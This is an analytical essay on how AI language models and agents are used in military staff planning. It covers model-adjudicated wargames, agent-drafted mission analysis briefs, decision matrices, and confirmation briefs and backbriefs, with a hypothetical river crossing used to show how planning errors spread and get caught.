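| Tanks at 0500, smoke at 0600 | No | The sections have not written the annexes yet |
| Battalion commander misreads the intent | No | He has not received the order yet |

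The missing task is the error the game is most likely to catch, because the officers know crossings from their own experience. A machine adjudicator that works from a list of friendly tasks might let both battalions cross despite the missing task.

The game can also help with the conflicting times, but only once the annexes arrive. If the matrix contains the agreed time for the smoke, an officer can then compare both annexes with it.

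A staff that skips the wargame gets none of this. Harrell found divisions that habitually skipped it, and Bies reports that smaller units also shorten or omit it when they are short of time. Schuler, in *War-Gaming*, calls course-of-action analysis the least understood step of the planning process. Much of the appeal of using a language model as umpire is that a faster game would remove the main excuse for skipping it, which is lack of time.

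### A language model as adjudicator

An instructor and two student officers at the Army's Command and General Staff College tried this and described the results in *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, February 2026). They used a general model comparable to GPT-4.1 that could read up to a million tokens (fragments of words) at once, and instructed it to act as an impartial adjudicator and analyst. They gave it doctrine manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities. They converted most of these into structured text, which the model could use more easily than whole files. A staff then wargamed two COAs in the usual turns.

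For the first course of action, the prompt set out every friendly action, function by function. The rulings kept favoring the friendly side, and officers often had to step in to keep the outcome realistic. For the second course of action, the team ran two agents in parallel, one with the same detailed prompt and the other with only the main effort and the key tasks. The staff found the rulings of the agent with the less detailed prompt far more realistic.

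The team's explanation is that too much detail kept the model from weighing everything else in its library. A simpler explanation may be that a long list of friendly actions, without an equally long list of enemy ones, gave the model more text about friendly success to work from. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, since it compared the prompts on a single COA and the staff's sense of realism was the only standard. Either way, if an agent has also drafted the synchronization matrix, a staff should be careful about pasting it into the adjudicator's prompt, because it would supply another long list of friendly actions.

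In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to fix, or pin in place, a defending force of more than five companies. The model left the friendly battalion at 75% of its combat power and the enemy at 40%. If all the companies were equally strong, the battalion lost less than one company and destroyed about three. The staff thought this was too optimistic.

When the officers asked for the reasoning, the model's reply cited the full effects of air support and artillery, which it attributed to the tables in its library. The planners had unknowingly assumed that this support would achieve much less. The team then reran the turn with weaker support.

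| Close air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Fully effective | Fully effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The team concluded that the model's logic had been sound and that it had exposed a hidden assumption in the staff's own analysis.

### What the reruns can establish

The claim about the hidden assumption is the stronger of the two. The planners learned from the dispute how much their view of the battle depended on assuming weak air and artillery support, which is useful even if the model's figures were wrong.

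The reruns are not enough to support the claim about sound logic. They show that friendly losses rise when support gets weaker, as expected, but a model that understated every loss by half would show the same pattern. Even if four different numbers were assigned at random, full support would rank first and doubly weak support last one time in twelve.

To show that 75% was about right, the team would have needed to compare it with something outside the model, such as a hand calculation from the same tables, a separate simulation, or rulings by experienced officers who had not seen the model's answer. The model's own explanation is weak evidence, because a model's explanation doesn't always match how it reached its answer. If the tables overstate the effects of artillery, the original ruling and all three reruns share the error.

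The reruns are not even strong evidence of consistency, because the team reports only one result for each combination. Epstein measured how often rerunning an AI adjudicator reverses an outcome, using 378 player actions from nine scripted games about an AI security incident. A player stated the odds of success, the adjudicator turned them into a target number, and a 20-sided die roll decided the outcome. Epstein used the same rolls in every run, so any change came from the adjudicator. A second run reversed 14% to 16% of the outcomes when Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target freely, and 3% to 6% when the same models could only adjust a target from the rulebook.

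Epstein's paper is an unreviewed preprint, and pass-or-fail rulings in a policy exercise may behave differently from combat losses. Still, the gap between 65% and 70% in the college's reruns could easily be due to chance. Running each combination twenty times would settle whether it is, and would cost little with a machine adjudicator.

The team also treated the staff's judgment inconsistently. It relied on that judgment to conclude that the simple prompt beat the detailed one, but sided with the model when the staff rejected the 75% figure. Both decisions may have been correct, but the experiment gives no rule for when to believe the officers and when to believe the model. The team also recommends the model as a critic of friendly plans on the grounds that it has no friendly bias, which is hard to reconcile with what happened in the first COA.

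### Whether more turns find more errors

The college had held a larger trial on 12 November 2025. Hauck (2026) reported on it for the Army in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, and the organizers described it in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*. Thirty-two students in two groups played a joint task force trying to restore sea access in the Indo-Pacific. They completed nine full turns in under three hours, while groups using the ordinary method finished one or two.

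For each turn, the students entered tasks and locations in a synchronization matrix, and an operator submitted the rows to the model with a short prompt. The model returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions, fuel and new intelligence. The officers then conferred for 60 to 90 seconds, queried or corrected the result, and moved on.

The increase per group is somewhere between two and four and a half times. The organizers call it fivefold, but they compare the total of nine turns for both groups with the one or two turns for each ordinary team. They also argue that the hundreds of random draws within each turn make nine turns equivalent to 900. Those draws show how widely the results would vary if the probability tables were right, but they cannot reveal a mistake in the tables.

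More turns give a staff more chances to find an error. If each turn has a 20% chance of exposing a given error, independently of the others, the staff would find it 36% of the time in two turns and 87% of the time in nine. But shared-source errors, which are in the data that every turn uses, stay hidden however many turns the staff plays. If 30% of errors are shared-source, the staff would find about 25% of all errors in two turns and about 61% in nine.

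The best evidence for longer games comes from the sixth turn, when the model identified a fuel shortage at a staging base, which the students responsible for supply had missed. A two-turn game would have ended before then. Machines are well suited to the tedious arithmetic of tracking fuel consumption over many turns. A longer game of the river crossing might similarly show that the brigade runs out of fuel if the convoy is late.

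Evidence beyond this one case is limited. According to the organizers, who had built the system they were assessing, students with the model identified 40% more risks and branches (alternative plans for when events take a different turn) than the other groups. The organizers give no counts and describe no check on whether the extra risks were real. They also did not plant errors in the plans to see how many the students would catch, so the trial cannot be used to estimate a detection rate.

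Each extra turn can also add errors, because the adjudicator makes its own. Officers had to correct optimistic estimates of losses, raise the lethality of enemy missiles, and insist that supply bases not move unless ordered to. They also had to repeat the background when the conversation exceeded the model's limit. An adult reads about 240 words a minute, so a 1,000-word ruling takes about four minutes to read. Some students presumably read while others typed, but a check of 60 to 90 seconds cannot have covered every figure.

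Slow turns also have some value because officers spend part of an ordinary half-hour turn arguing about who will be where. During that argument, someone is likely to notice that nobody controls the traffic at the bridge. It is therefore unclear whether nine quick turns reveal more errors than two slow ones. The college could find out by planting the same errors in both kinds of game.

### A separate simulation as the test

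A simulation can supply the outside comparison that the college's experiment lacked. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, built a system in which language-model agents write plans for an air attack and a simulator tests them. Bombers and fighters try to destroy a command center behind several layers of air defense. The simulator keeps track of positions, ammunition and damage, and it determines hits by a formula. At distance d, a weapon with maximum range R hits with probability

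p = p₀ × (α + β(1 − d/R)),

where p₀ is its basic hit probability and α and β add up to 1. Beyond R, the probability is zero. If p₀ is 60% and α and β are both 0.5, a shot at half the maximum range hits 45% of the time. An officer may think the formula is wrong, but he can read it, and it gives the same odds every time.

The attackers carried out each plan without adapting it, so the result reflected the plan alone. The researchers used three defenders: a simple script; GLM-5, a general language model; and Qwen3-8B, a smaller model they had trained on data from the simulator to predict where the attackers would go. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over an easy and a difficult scenario.

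| Model that wrote the plans | Scripted defender | GLM-5 as defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 5% | 50% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 87% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 77% | 49% |

The plans did far better against the general language model, GLM-5, than against any other defender. A staff that used GLM-5 to play the enemy would have seen the weakest planner succeed half the time with plans that the trained defender almost always beat. The size of the gap is uncertain because some of the GLM-5 figures appear to come from only three runs, compared with about 75 for the other defenders.

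The trained defender's advantage over the simple script is much smaller. Huang and colleagues claim in their abstract that it raises the rate of defeated attacks by 31.8% compared with a rule-based check. In the six settings behind the table, the rate rises from about 60% to 66%, a relative increase of 12%.

Training can also make the simulated enemy worse. In another test, one plan succeeded 62% of the time against a defender without a predictive model and 90% of the time against one trained in the standard way. When the researchers changed the training to give more weight to the bombers, the plan's success rate fell to 53%. They suspect that decoys had misled the standard version. The plan was the same in all three cases, so the 90% mostly reflects the weakness of the simulated enemy, which a commander who saw only that figure would not know.

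A third comparison most closely resembles the college's use of a model as judge. Huang and colleagues had a language model and human experts rank seven plans without playing them out, then ranked the same plans by simulation. The experts' ranking differed from the simulation's only in the order of the top two. The model ranked fourth a plan that came sixth in the simulation after taking severe losses. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the experts' agreement with the simulation was 0.96 and the model's was 0.82. Seven plans are too few to say much about experts and models in general, and agreement with a simulator does not show that a ranking would hold in combat.

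This simulator is also much simpler than the situation a brigade faces. Its battlefield is two-dimensional, each engagement lasts at most 20 seconds, and although ammunition can run out, the simulator tracks neither fuel nor bridges. To simulate the river crossing, somebody would have to enter the bridge's load limit. If they entered 50 tons, the program could reject a 70-ton tank at once, much as IFPV rejects plans that violate its limits on resources and timing and returns them for repair. But the program would let the tank cross if they copied the 80-ton figure from the mission analysis.

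Some developers combine the two approaches. GenWar, a tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lets players use AI in a wargame but takes its results from an established simulation framework. AFCEA, a defense technology association, reported that GenWar produces results in about a minute, though in much less detail than a modeling study that takes months. A staff can at least examine the rules of such a simulation separately from the language model.

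Human umpires are not a fully reliable standard either, and wargamers have long tried to limit the damage they can do. Epstein cites the wargame specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that the umpire is the dominant player because his rulings determine what everyone else sees. One simple remedy is for umpires to write down the main assumptions behind each ruling. Another is for several umpires to estimate the odds independently, reveal their numbers at the same time and take the median.

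A panel of models does not reproduce all the benefits. Epstein's panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rulebook had produced. The reversals went in both directions, so the total number of successes changed by only eight, and most of the reversals were not visible in the overall success rate. The spread of the judges' estimates did not indicate which rulings were fragile, although human umpires treat that spread as useful information. Written reasons still help, because an engineer who reads "bridge rated at 80 tons" beside a ruling can dispute that specific claim.

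### Plans that win on false assumptions

Gerber (*Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, 2026) argues that no amount of wargaming can replace a direct examination of a plan's assumptions. A wargame tests the plan against an enemy's actions and reveals problems in carrying it out. A plan can do well in a wargame and still rest on false assumptions about supplies, allies or politics.

Gerber, a RAND researcher, saw this while serving on a team at US Central Command that challenged the command's plans. In 2013 those plans assumed that Afghan forces would keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The team disputed both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. A wargame that assumed a capable Afghan army could have run for days without anyone questioning whether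 that army would fight.

Wargamers can reply that a good game does expose some assumptions. The dispute at the college revealed what the planners believed about air support, and the fuel shortage in the sixth turn showed that the supply plan was flawed. If someone had played the Afghan army as an independent force, free to surrender or go home, a game might have exposed that assumption too.

The reply is right about assumptions that a player or a rule can change during the game, but the game shows only how much the plan depends on them. If the staff plays a turn with the fuel convoy six hours late and the attack stalls, it learns that the attack depends on when the convoy arrives, but somebody still has to call the supply unit to find out when that will be.

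Exposing a flaw in a plan also does not guarantee that it will be corrected. Gerber recalls that planners at Central Command accepted the alternatives as possible but rarely managed to work them into formal plans. They had not been ordered to write contingency plans and were not required to show the alternatives to decision-makers. Gerber wants red teams, which challenge a plan's reasoning from within the command, to have a fixed place in the process.

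If machine-run turns took little effort, it would be much more practical for a staff to replay a critical turn once for each assumption on its list, treating that assumption as false. At the college's pace of about 20 minutes a turn, testing ten assumptions would take a little over three hours. But this test would miss two of the errors in the river-crossing plan. The agent recorded the 80-ton limit and the convoy's arrival time as facts, so neither would be on the list of assumptions.

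## Briefings at which the commander decides

The commander can question what his staff treats as fact at several set briefings. At the mission analysis brief, the staff explains how it understands the task. Before the wargame, according to the handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, the staff briefs him on the courses of action (COAs) it has developed, with updated facts and assumptions, and he decides which COAs to keep. At the decision brief, after the wargame, the staff recommends one of them. Each time he sees a summary, so the errors he can find depend on what it contains and on what else he has read.

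### The mission analysis brief

The 2016 text of the U.S. Army staff manual lists seventeen items for this brief. (The Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced the manual's planning chapters.) The staff begins with the missions of the two headquarters above it and proposes its own mission statement. It also covers the enemy, the terrain, the unit's tasks, the forces available and the initial risk assessment. The manual lists facts and assumptions together as one item.

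For the river crossing, the engineer officer would report that the bridge holds 80 tons, and the operations officer would conclude that the tanks can use it. The commander can ask where the figure comes from or what the brigade will do if the fuel convoy is late. Under the manual, he and the staff should discuss the facts and assumptions, but they choose which questions to ask.

During the brief or soon after, the commander approves the mission statement, a list of the information he needs for his main decisions, and the criteria and weights for comparing COAs. He then issues his intent, usually in three to five sentences, and guidance that may rule out some COAs. The manual doesn't require him to approve the facts separately, so the 80-ton figure can enter the plan without anyone having decided that it is right.

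How the staff treats a statement depends on whether they call it a fact or an assumption. The handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned defines a fact as a true statement or one that people consider true at the time, so the 80 tons is a fact until somebody doubts it. The staff should request information to replace each assumption with a fact, consider assumptions when assessing risk, and prepare an alternative in case a key one fails. When the agent records the convoy's arrival as a fact, the staff does none of this. The handbook warns that an unstated assumption may be more dangerous than a stated one that turns out to be wrong.

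According to the U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article on preventable planning problems, some staffs rush this step and jump straight to developing courses of action, and not all commanders give the guidance that doctrine calls for. Divisions spread the work over a daily routine, and Harrell likens their daily update brief to a short mission analysis. This gives the staff a daily chance to catch a wrong fact, provided somebody goes back to the reports instead of just updating yesterday's slides.

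### The decision brief

At the decision brief, the staff presents each course of action with its assumptions, advantages, disadvantages, risks and a summary of its wargame results, then recommends one. The manual says the staff should tell the commander about any significant disagreement over the recommendation, which gives an engineer with doubts about a bridge a way to be heard. But if every staff section has worked from the same AI-generated draft, there may be no disagreement to report.

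If the commander changes a course of action (COA), the staff wargames the new version and briefs him again. If he rejects them all, the staff returns to COA development (step 3). The facts, including the 80 tons, come from mission analysis (step 2), so they stay in place even then unless somebody asks to reopen that step.

After the commander chooses a course of action (COA), its text becomes the concept of operations in the order, and its sketch becomes the basis of the order's map overlay. The table shows what each approval settles.

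| Item | Who approves it, and when | What then depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | The commander, at the mission analysis brief or soon after | The second warning order and the battalions' early plans |
| Evaluation criteria and weights | The commander, at the mission analysis brief | The comparison of COAs |
| Facts and assumptions | Nobody separately | All of the other items |
| Chosen COA | The commander, after the decision brief | The third warning order, the concept of operations and the annexes |

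The commander also states how much risk he will accept. If a risk could endanger the higher headquarters' mission, he needs the higher commander's approval. A bridge collapse would be such a risk, because the second brigade could not pass through. But a commander who believes the bridge holds 80 tons has no reason to raise that risk with the division.

### A decision matrix with one wrong entry

Staffs often support their recommendation with a decision matrix. They rank the COAs on each criterion, with 1 as the best, multiply each rank by the criterion's weight and add up the results. The COA with the lowest total is rated best. Suppose the staff planning the river crossing compares a COA that sends the tanks over first with one that sends lighter vehicles first. Speed counts double, and the weighted ranks are in brackets.

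| Criterion | Weight | Tanks first | Lighter vehicles first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 1 (2) | 2 (4) |
| Simplicity | 1 | 1 (1) | 2 (2) |
| Fuel needed | 1 | 2 (2) | 1 (1) |
| Exposure to enemy fire | 1 | 2 (2) | 1 (1) |
| Weighted total | | 7 | 8 |

The staff recommends sending the tanks first. But it ranked the COAs on speed as if the tanks could drive straight onto the bridge. The bridge's true limit is 50 tons, so the tanks would have to wait for a floating bridge, and this COA would be the slower one. Correcting that one ranking reverses the recommendation.

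A wrong weight can have the same effect. Suppose the ranks are those in the first table, but the staff doubled the weight for speed when the commander wanted fuel to count double.

| Version of the matrix | Tanks first | Lighter vehicles first | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As briefed | 7 | 8 | Tanks first |
| With the speed ranking corrected | 9 | 6 | Lighter vehicles first |
| With the double weight on fuel | 8 | 7 | Lighter vehicles first |

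The two totals add up to 15 in every version, so checking the addition doesn't reveal an error. A commander who has kept the list of weights he approved could spot the wrong weight by comparing the list with the slide. To spot the wrong ranking, he would need the crossing times and the load limit behind them, which are not on the slide.

The manual's own sample matrix is just as fragile. It has five criteria, and the second COA wins by 10 points to 11, with the lower total winning. Reversing the ranks on any of the three criteria that the second COA leads would make the first COA the winner. If the reversal were on maneuver, which counts double, the first COA would win by 9 to 12.

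Schropfer (2016), an Army captain, used a smaller example to show that a misplaced weight can reverse the result. The lower score wins, and one COA wins 4 to 5 when the more important of two criteria counts double but loses 5 to 4 when the less important one does. In his example of a weight that is too large, one COA ranked first on three of four criteria, but a weight of 6 on the fourth left the two COAs tied at 18 points each.

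Ranks also don't show how far apart the COAs are. The fastest COA gets a 1 whether it is faster by two minutes or two hours. The manual warns that the rankings and weights can be highly subjective, and suggests that comparing COAs one criterion at a time is probably more useful than comparing totals. The commander can choose a COA that doesn't score best in the matrix.

Looking at one criterion at a time would help here. If the commander asks how the staff worked out the speed ranking, they will tell him that the tanks need forty minutes on the bridge. If he asks what that time assumes, they will say that the bridge holds 80 tons. Nobody would consult the engineer report unless he also asked where the 80-ton figure comes from.

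Doctrine also requires each COA to be feasible, meaning that it can accomplish the mission with the time, space and resources available. This test should remove an impossible COA before it reaches the matrix. A plan to drive 70-ton tanks over a bridge that can hold only 50 tons should fail, but it passes if the staff uses the incorrect figure of 80 tons.

### Signing the order

The commander gives one more approval when he signs the order. Under the manual, the staff makes two comparisons before he signs. In reconciliation, they compare the base order with all its attachments and look for gaps and contradictions. This is the first check in the process that can expose the conflict between the tanks at 0500 and the smoke at 0600. In the crosswalk, they compare the order with those of the higher headquarters and neighboring units.

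Neither comparison is likely to expose the other planning errors. The annexes agree on the load limit and the convoy's arrival time, and the division's order doesn't mention traffic control.

The commander normally doesn't sign the attachments, although the manual says he should review them before signing the base order. If he read only the base order, he would see the timing of the tanks but perhaps not of the smoke. In division exercises, Harrell saw a single planner compile the annexes just before publication, which may leave little time to compare them with the base order.

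### The commander's own analysis

Doctrine's main protection against a bad brief is the commander's own mission analysis, which he does while the staff does its own. If he has read the engineer report and written down "50 tons", he will notice at once if a slide gives 80, even if he isn't good at finding errors in slides.

No commander can read everything. Suppose the mission analysis contains 60 facts, one of them wrong, and he has time to check ten against the original documents. If he picks them at random, he has a one in six chance of finding the error. He will do much better if he picks the facts the operation depends on. For example, before a river crossing, an experienced commander would probably check the facts about the bridge.

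Now suppose an agent condenses the division's order and its attached reports into four pages, and both the commander and the staff work from those. The commander may still see a risk that the staff has played down, or prefer another COA. But his notes also contain the 80-ton figure, so the misreading has become a shared-source error that his analysis can't expose. He may even trust the figure more because it appears in both his notes and the staff's.

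A commander short of time has good reason to read the four pages instead of the originals, which could easily run to hundreds, but he has other sources. The manual recommends holding informal meetings with key staff members before the brief, and he can use these to ask the engineer what the report says. It also recommends consulting subordinate commanders before a decision, because they are closer to the operation and can describe the situation more accurately. If a battalion's scouts have seen the bridge, their commander may know something about it that didn't come from the agent's summary.

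### Fourteen students against two with agents

The Army's Command and General Staff College has tried using agents to draft the mission analysis brief. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and a student officer, describes the experiment. Fourteen students did the analysis in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. Two others built agents on Vantage, a Palantir data platform, to produce a parallel brief. They began with three agents and later added a fourth to write the slides.

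| Agent | What it worked from | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | All scenario documents, doctrine, the commander's guidance | Running estimates, tasks, facts and assumptions, shortfalls, risks |
| Intelligence | The base order, the intelligence annex, doctrine | Descriptions of the terrain and enemy, intelligence gaps |
| Combined | The products of the first two agents | Timeline, problem statement, mission statement, evaluation criteria |
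| Brief | The products of the other agents | The slides |

The fourth agent had no direct access to the scenario documents. It could make the slides consistent with the other agents' products, but it couldn't compare them with the order.

The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1. To avoid bias, the team used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write the agents' instructions. Stronger models are now available and might read the documents more accurately, but a stronger model in the fourth position would still not receive the order.

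The human group took about five hours, according to the article, although the times it gives for analysis, slides and rehearsal add up to five and a half. The team using agents took two hours, including one to set up the agents, so a staff with its agents ready might need only one hour. The difference in labor is even larger, because if all fourteen students worked the full five hours, they spent 70 person-hours on the brief, compared with four for the other team.

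### What the equivalence ratings measure

The article rates the agents' brief as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that relied heavily on visuals. The intelligence section scored 30% with visuals included. The agent could describe the terrain and the enemy's likely positions in words but couldn't draw a map of them. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted a Palantir platform to develop courses of action, and they also found weak graphics to be among the main limitations. Their paper, *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, also reports inconsistent outputs and problems in how the system interpreted data.

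The 90% may cover only about half of the brief. If the overall 60% is a simple average over the slides, and the visual slides scored 30% like the intelligence section, then half of the slides were visual (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%). The missing maps also make errors harder to find. A map of the river crossing would show two battalions' routes meeting at one bridge, and an officer might well ask who controls the traffic.

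Equivalence here means likeness to the students' brief, with 100% for an exact match. If the students had made a mistake, agents that copied it would have scored higher than agents that got it right. The scale also can't record improvements, though the article describes the agents' mission statements as clearer and more concise than the students'.

The article also doesn't say who rated the briefs or how. To find out whether the agents' brief was correct, the college would have to check each claim in both briefs against the order and count the false and missing ones. Even a brief with a 90% rating could contain the wrong load limit, because one wrong figure would hardly change how similar it is to another brief.

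### How errors reach the slides

Suppose the brigade uses the same four agents for the river crossing. The first agent misreads the bridge table and lists 80 tons as a fact. The third builds a timeline in which the tanks cross at once. The fourth writes a slide that says "Bridge supports all brigade vehicles". The slide leaves out the 80-ton figure, which someone could have recognized as wrong, and the fourth agent can't look up the report.

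If the commander asks where the claim comes from, an engineer who wrote his own estimate has read the report and may remember its figure of 50 tons. An engineer who received the estimate from an agent may know only what is on the slide. He can check the report, but the briefing will probably continue while he does.

Each time someone condenses a text, they may drop the conditions attached to a statement. The logistics annex might read "the convoy should arrive at 0200 if the road stays open". This might become "convoy expected at 0200" in the running estimate, "fuel resupply, 0200" in the timeline, and "fuel: sufficient" on the slide. Perhaps only the last step adds anything false, but together the steps turn a conditional forecast into a claim that there is enough fuel.

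In the college's design, a statement from the order could pass through three agents before it reached a slide. Suppose each agent kept a condition in the statement 80% of the time, independently of the others. About half of the conditions would then reach the slide (0.8^3 ≈ 51%). At 90% each, 73% would. These rates are hypothetical, and the college did not count what its agents left out or overstated. Human staffs condense material too, but the officer who shortened a statement is usually in the room and can say what he left out.

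Omissions are harder to see than false claims because there is nothing on the slide for the commander to question. The agents' brief at the college had no risk assessments, which the team traced to gaps in the instructions. Yet the article lists risks among the first agent's tasks. That agent may have identified some that later agents were never instructed to include.

Anyone with the manual's seventeen-item outline could notice a missing heading, but the outline wouldn't help them notice an item missing under one. For example, the agents' task slide for the river crossing might list a dozen tasks, sorted into specified and implied, and leave out traffic control. To notice the omission, the commander needs his own list or a memory of a crossing that went badly.

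The missing risk assessment would also make the fuel error harder to catch. The staff should use that assessment to consider what happens if an assumption fails, and a logistics officer might have pointed out then that nobody had confirmed the convoy. The team could add risk to the instructions next time, but the instructions would still omit anything their writer hadn't thought of.

### The reply to the charge of over-reliance

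The article discusses several objections to using agents this way. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Another is that junior officers will lose the ability to do the analysis themselves. A third is that a well-organized text may hide conflicts between priorities that a human staff would have argued about.

The two writers accept that these concerns are legitimate. They say people should validate the agents' work, units should train staffs to give agents good instructions, and the commander and staff should keep control of decisions. They recommend treating the agents' products with the same skepticism as any staff recommendation. They think good use of agents could even sharpen officers' skills by freeing them from routine drafting to work on harder problems.

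This is reasonable advice, but the experiment doesn't show that it works. The article says that human validation directly reduces the risks, but it doesn't report how many errors people found in the agents' products. The two hours consist of one hour for setup and one for generating the products, with no time listed for checking them. If the two students had spent the three hours they saved on checking, they would have added six person-hours, far fewer than the 70 in which fourteen people read the documents themselves. Experiments on people would be needed to find out whether officers stay skeptical of a fluent draft.

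The same skepticism is also harder to apply to an agent. A commander who doubts a staff officer's recommendation can ask how the officer reached it, and the officer may admit to guessing. An agent that has seen only other agents' summaries can't report what the order contained. To check, someone would have to go back through the earlier products, and the article describes no record linking each statement on a slide to its source.

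The article also claims that the agents revealed hidden assumptions, though it gives no example. If they did, that would be useful, because the commander can question an assumption once the staff has stated it. An agent could quickly list every statement in a draft that no document confirms, which might have caught the fuel convoy error.

The team noticed the missing risk assessments, which is the best evidence for human oversight in the experiment. But they were comparing the agents' brief with one that fourteen other people had written from the original documents, and a staff that uses agents to save labor will not have a second brief.

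## Confirmation briefs and backbriefs

After the commander signs the order, it goes to people who mostly took no part in writing it. *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026), the U.S. Marine Corps' official planning manual, warns that at first only the small group that wrote an order understands it well, and that it is unwise to send out a signed copy and expect everyone else to understand it.

A confirmation brief tests whether the subordinate has understood the order, and a backbrief tests the plan he has since made from it.

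### Who briefs whom, and when

Older Army guidance treats both briefs as types of rehearsal. According to *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, part of a 1998 Army newsletter, a subordinate gives a confirmation brief after receiving any instructions, not just a full order, and states both his task and its purpose. He gives backbriefs throughout planning, so the commander can clarify his intent while the subordinate's plan is still easy to change. The commander also uses backbriefs to look for problems in the subordinate's concept of operations and in his own.

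A 1991 newsletter, *Types of Rehearsals*, used the word "backbrief" for both the confirmation brief and the backbrief. The first took place where the commander had issued the order, and subordinates were not supposed to leave until they could state their mission and all their specified and implied tasks. The second took place after they had made their plans, ideally at a spot overlooking the ground. At battalion level, the operations officer could hear this second brief in the commander's place.

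The 1998 definition of the confirmation brief no longer mentions implied tasks. This omission makes the brief less useful for the river crossing, because a battalion commander who has to list his implied tasks may well ask who is controlling traffic at the bridge.

Under the Marine Corps manual, a subordinate giving a confirmation brief covers the same points as in the Army version and also discusses his draft course of action (COA) or finished concept of operations. The higher commander can then find gaps in the plan and discrepancies between his plan and his subordinates'. Marine Corps University's *Confirmation Brief*, a teaching module, places the brief after the drills that introduce the plan to the units, when it can still provide last-minute feedback.

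The Marine version therefore serves much of the purpose of the Army's backbrief. A subordinate who has only just heard the order has no draft to discuss, so he can reveal a gap only by asking a good question. It therefore matters which kind of confirmation brief a unit reports having held. The Marine definition may change, since the Corps announced in January 2026 that it would immediately start planning a rewrite or major revision of the manual.

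*I Don’t Know What I’ve Said Until You Tell Me* (Crissman, 2022) describes why a commander might want both kinds of brief. In early 2007, Crissman led a task force of 850 soldiers in Iraq's Anbar Province and planned to clear a city and hold it jointly with Iraqi police. He wanted to use the briefs to confirm that his team understood the plan, verify that they were ready, and find the greatest risks while he was still refining the plan.

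### An accurate confirmation of a wrong order

Suppose the commander of the lead battalion says in his confirmation brief that his tanks will start crossing the road bridge at 0500 and that he will hold the far bank so the second brigade can pass through. He has understood the brigade commander exactly, but the plan is still flawed because the bridge holds only 50 tons and each tank weighs about 70.

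The brigade commander has compared the statement with his own order, so he knows that the order was understood but not whether it is right. An incorrect order that everyone understands may even be more dangerous than a confusing one, which would at least prompt questions.

The confirmation also gives the error more authority. The Marine Corps Association lists confirmation briefs among the inputs to problem framing, the Marine equivalent of mission analysis, so what a commander has confirmed can become the starting point of another plan. The U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* says participants in a combined arms rehearsal generally do not go back over what an order, confirmation brief or backbrief has already covered. This saves time, but the choice of bridge might never come up again.

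A backbrief has a better chance of exposing the brigade's errors, because the battalion has worked through the problem with its own vehicles, routes and timings. *Rehearsal Scripts*, an appendix to an Army guide, says subordinates need planning time before the higher unit's rehearsal, partly to resolve issues they find in its order.

| Error | Confirmation brief right after the order | Backbrief |
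|---|---|---|
| Load limit of 80 tons instead of 50 | Almost never | Only if the battalion has its own information about the bridge |
| Fuel convoy treated as certain | Rarely | Sometimes, when the battalion works out how far its fuel will take it |
| No unit assigned to traffic control | Sometimes, if both battalion commanders explain how their tasks fit together | Often, if the commander compares both battalions' crossing times |
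| Tanks at 0500, smoke at 0600 | Sometimes, if the artillery commander also briefs | Often, if the battalion includes the smoke in its schedule |
| Battalion commander misreads the intent | Often, if he uses his own words | Usually, because his plan continues to the town |

These entries are judgments about what each brief brings into view. Nobody has measured them.

The load limit example shows that repeating the work is not enough. The battalion's engineer may carefully compare the weight of his tanks with the limit in the order and find that 70 is less than 80. To discover that the limit is wrong, he would need to read the original report or hear from scouts who had seen a weight sign on the bridge.

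Whether a backbrief exposes a missing task or conflicting times depends on who hears it. Two battalions' plans can each be sound on their own but have both units using the same bridge at the same time. If the brigade commander hears one backbrief in the morning and his operations officer hears the other in the afternoon, neither may notice the conflict.

The backbrief is more thorough than the confirmation brief, but it also comes later. If the brigade issues its order after 24 of its 72 hours, a confirmation brief leaves almost 48 hours for corrections. A battalion that then takes a third of the remaining time to plan would give its backbrief around hour 40, with 32 hours left. If an error is found only then, the division has lost 16 hours it could have spent moving a floating bridge. The battalion can reduce the delay by giving an earlier backbrief on the plan it has begun from the warning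 orders.

### How often commanders and subordinates understand each other

No published study appears to have measured what share of misunderstandings military confirmation briefs detect. To measure this, researchers would have to record the misunderstandings present before the brief and count how many the commander found.

The closest evidence comes from *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000), which reports an experiment with four active-duty US Army battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order and had a week to write his own order with his staff. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to make their plans, which they briefed back to their battalion commander.

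After those backbriefs, the researchers presented two unexpected situations. In one, the company could not complete its task but could still help achieve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander said what he would expect each company commander to do, and the company commanders separately said what they would do. He then judged whether their answers matched his. In every case, his written intent contained enough information to guide a decision.

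| Result | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| The battalion commander judged that the answers did not match | 15 |
| He accepted an answer that was substantially different from his own | 3 |
| The answers matched only because the company commander had misread the situation | 3 |
| The answers matched for sound reasons | 11 |
| Total | 32 |

The battalion commanders thought they had been understood in 17 of the 32 cases (53%), but the researchers counted only 11 (34%). Length of service under the same battalion commander, which ranged from one week to 21 months, made no apparent difference.

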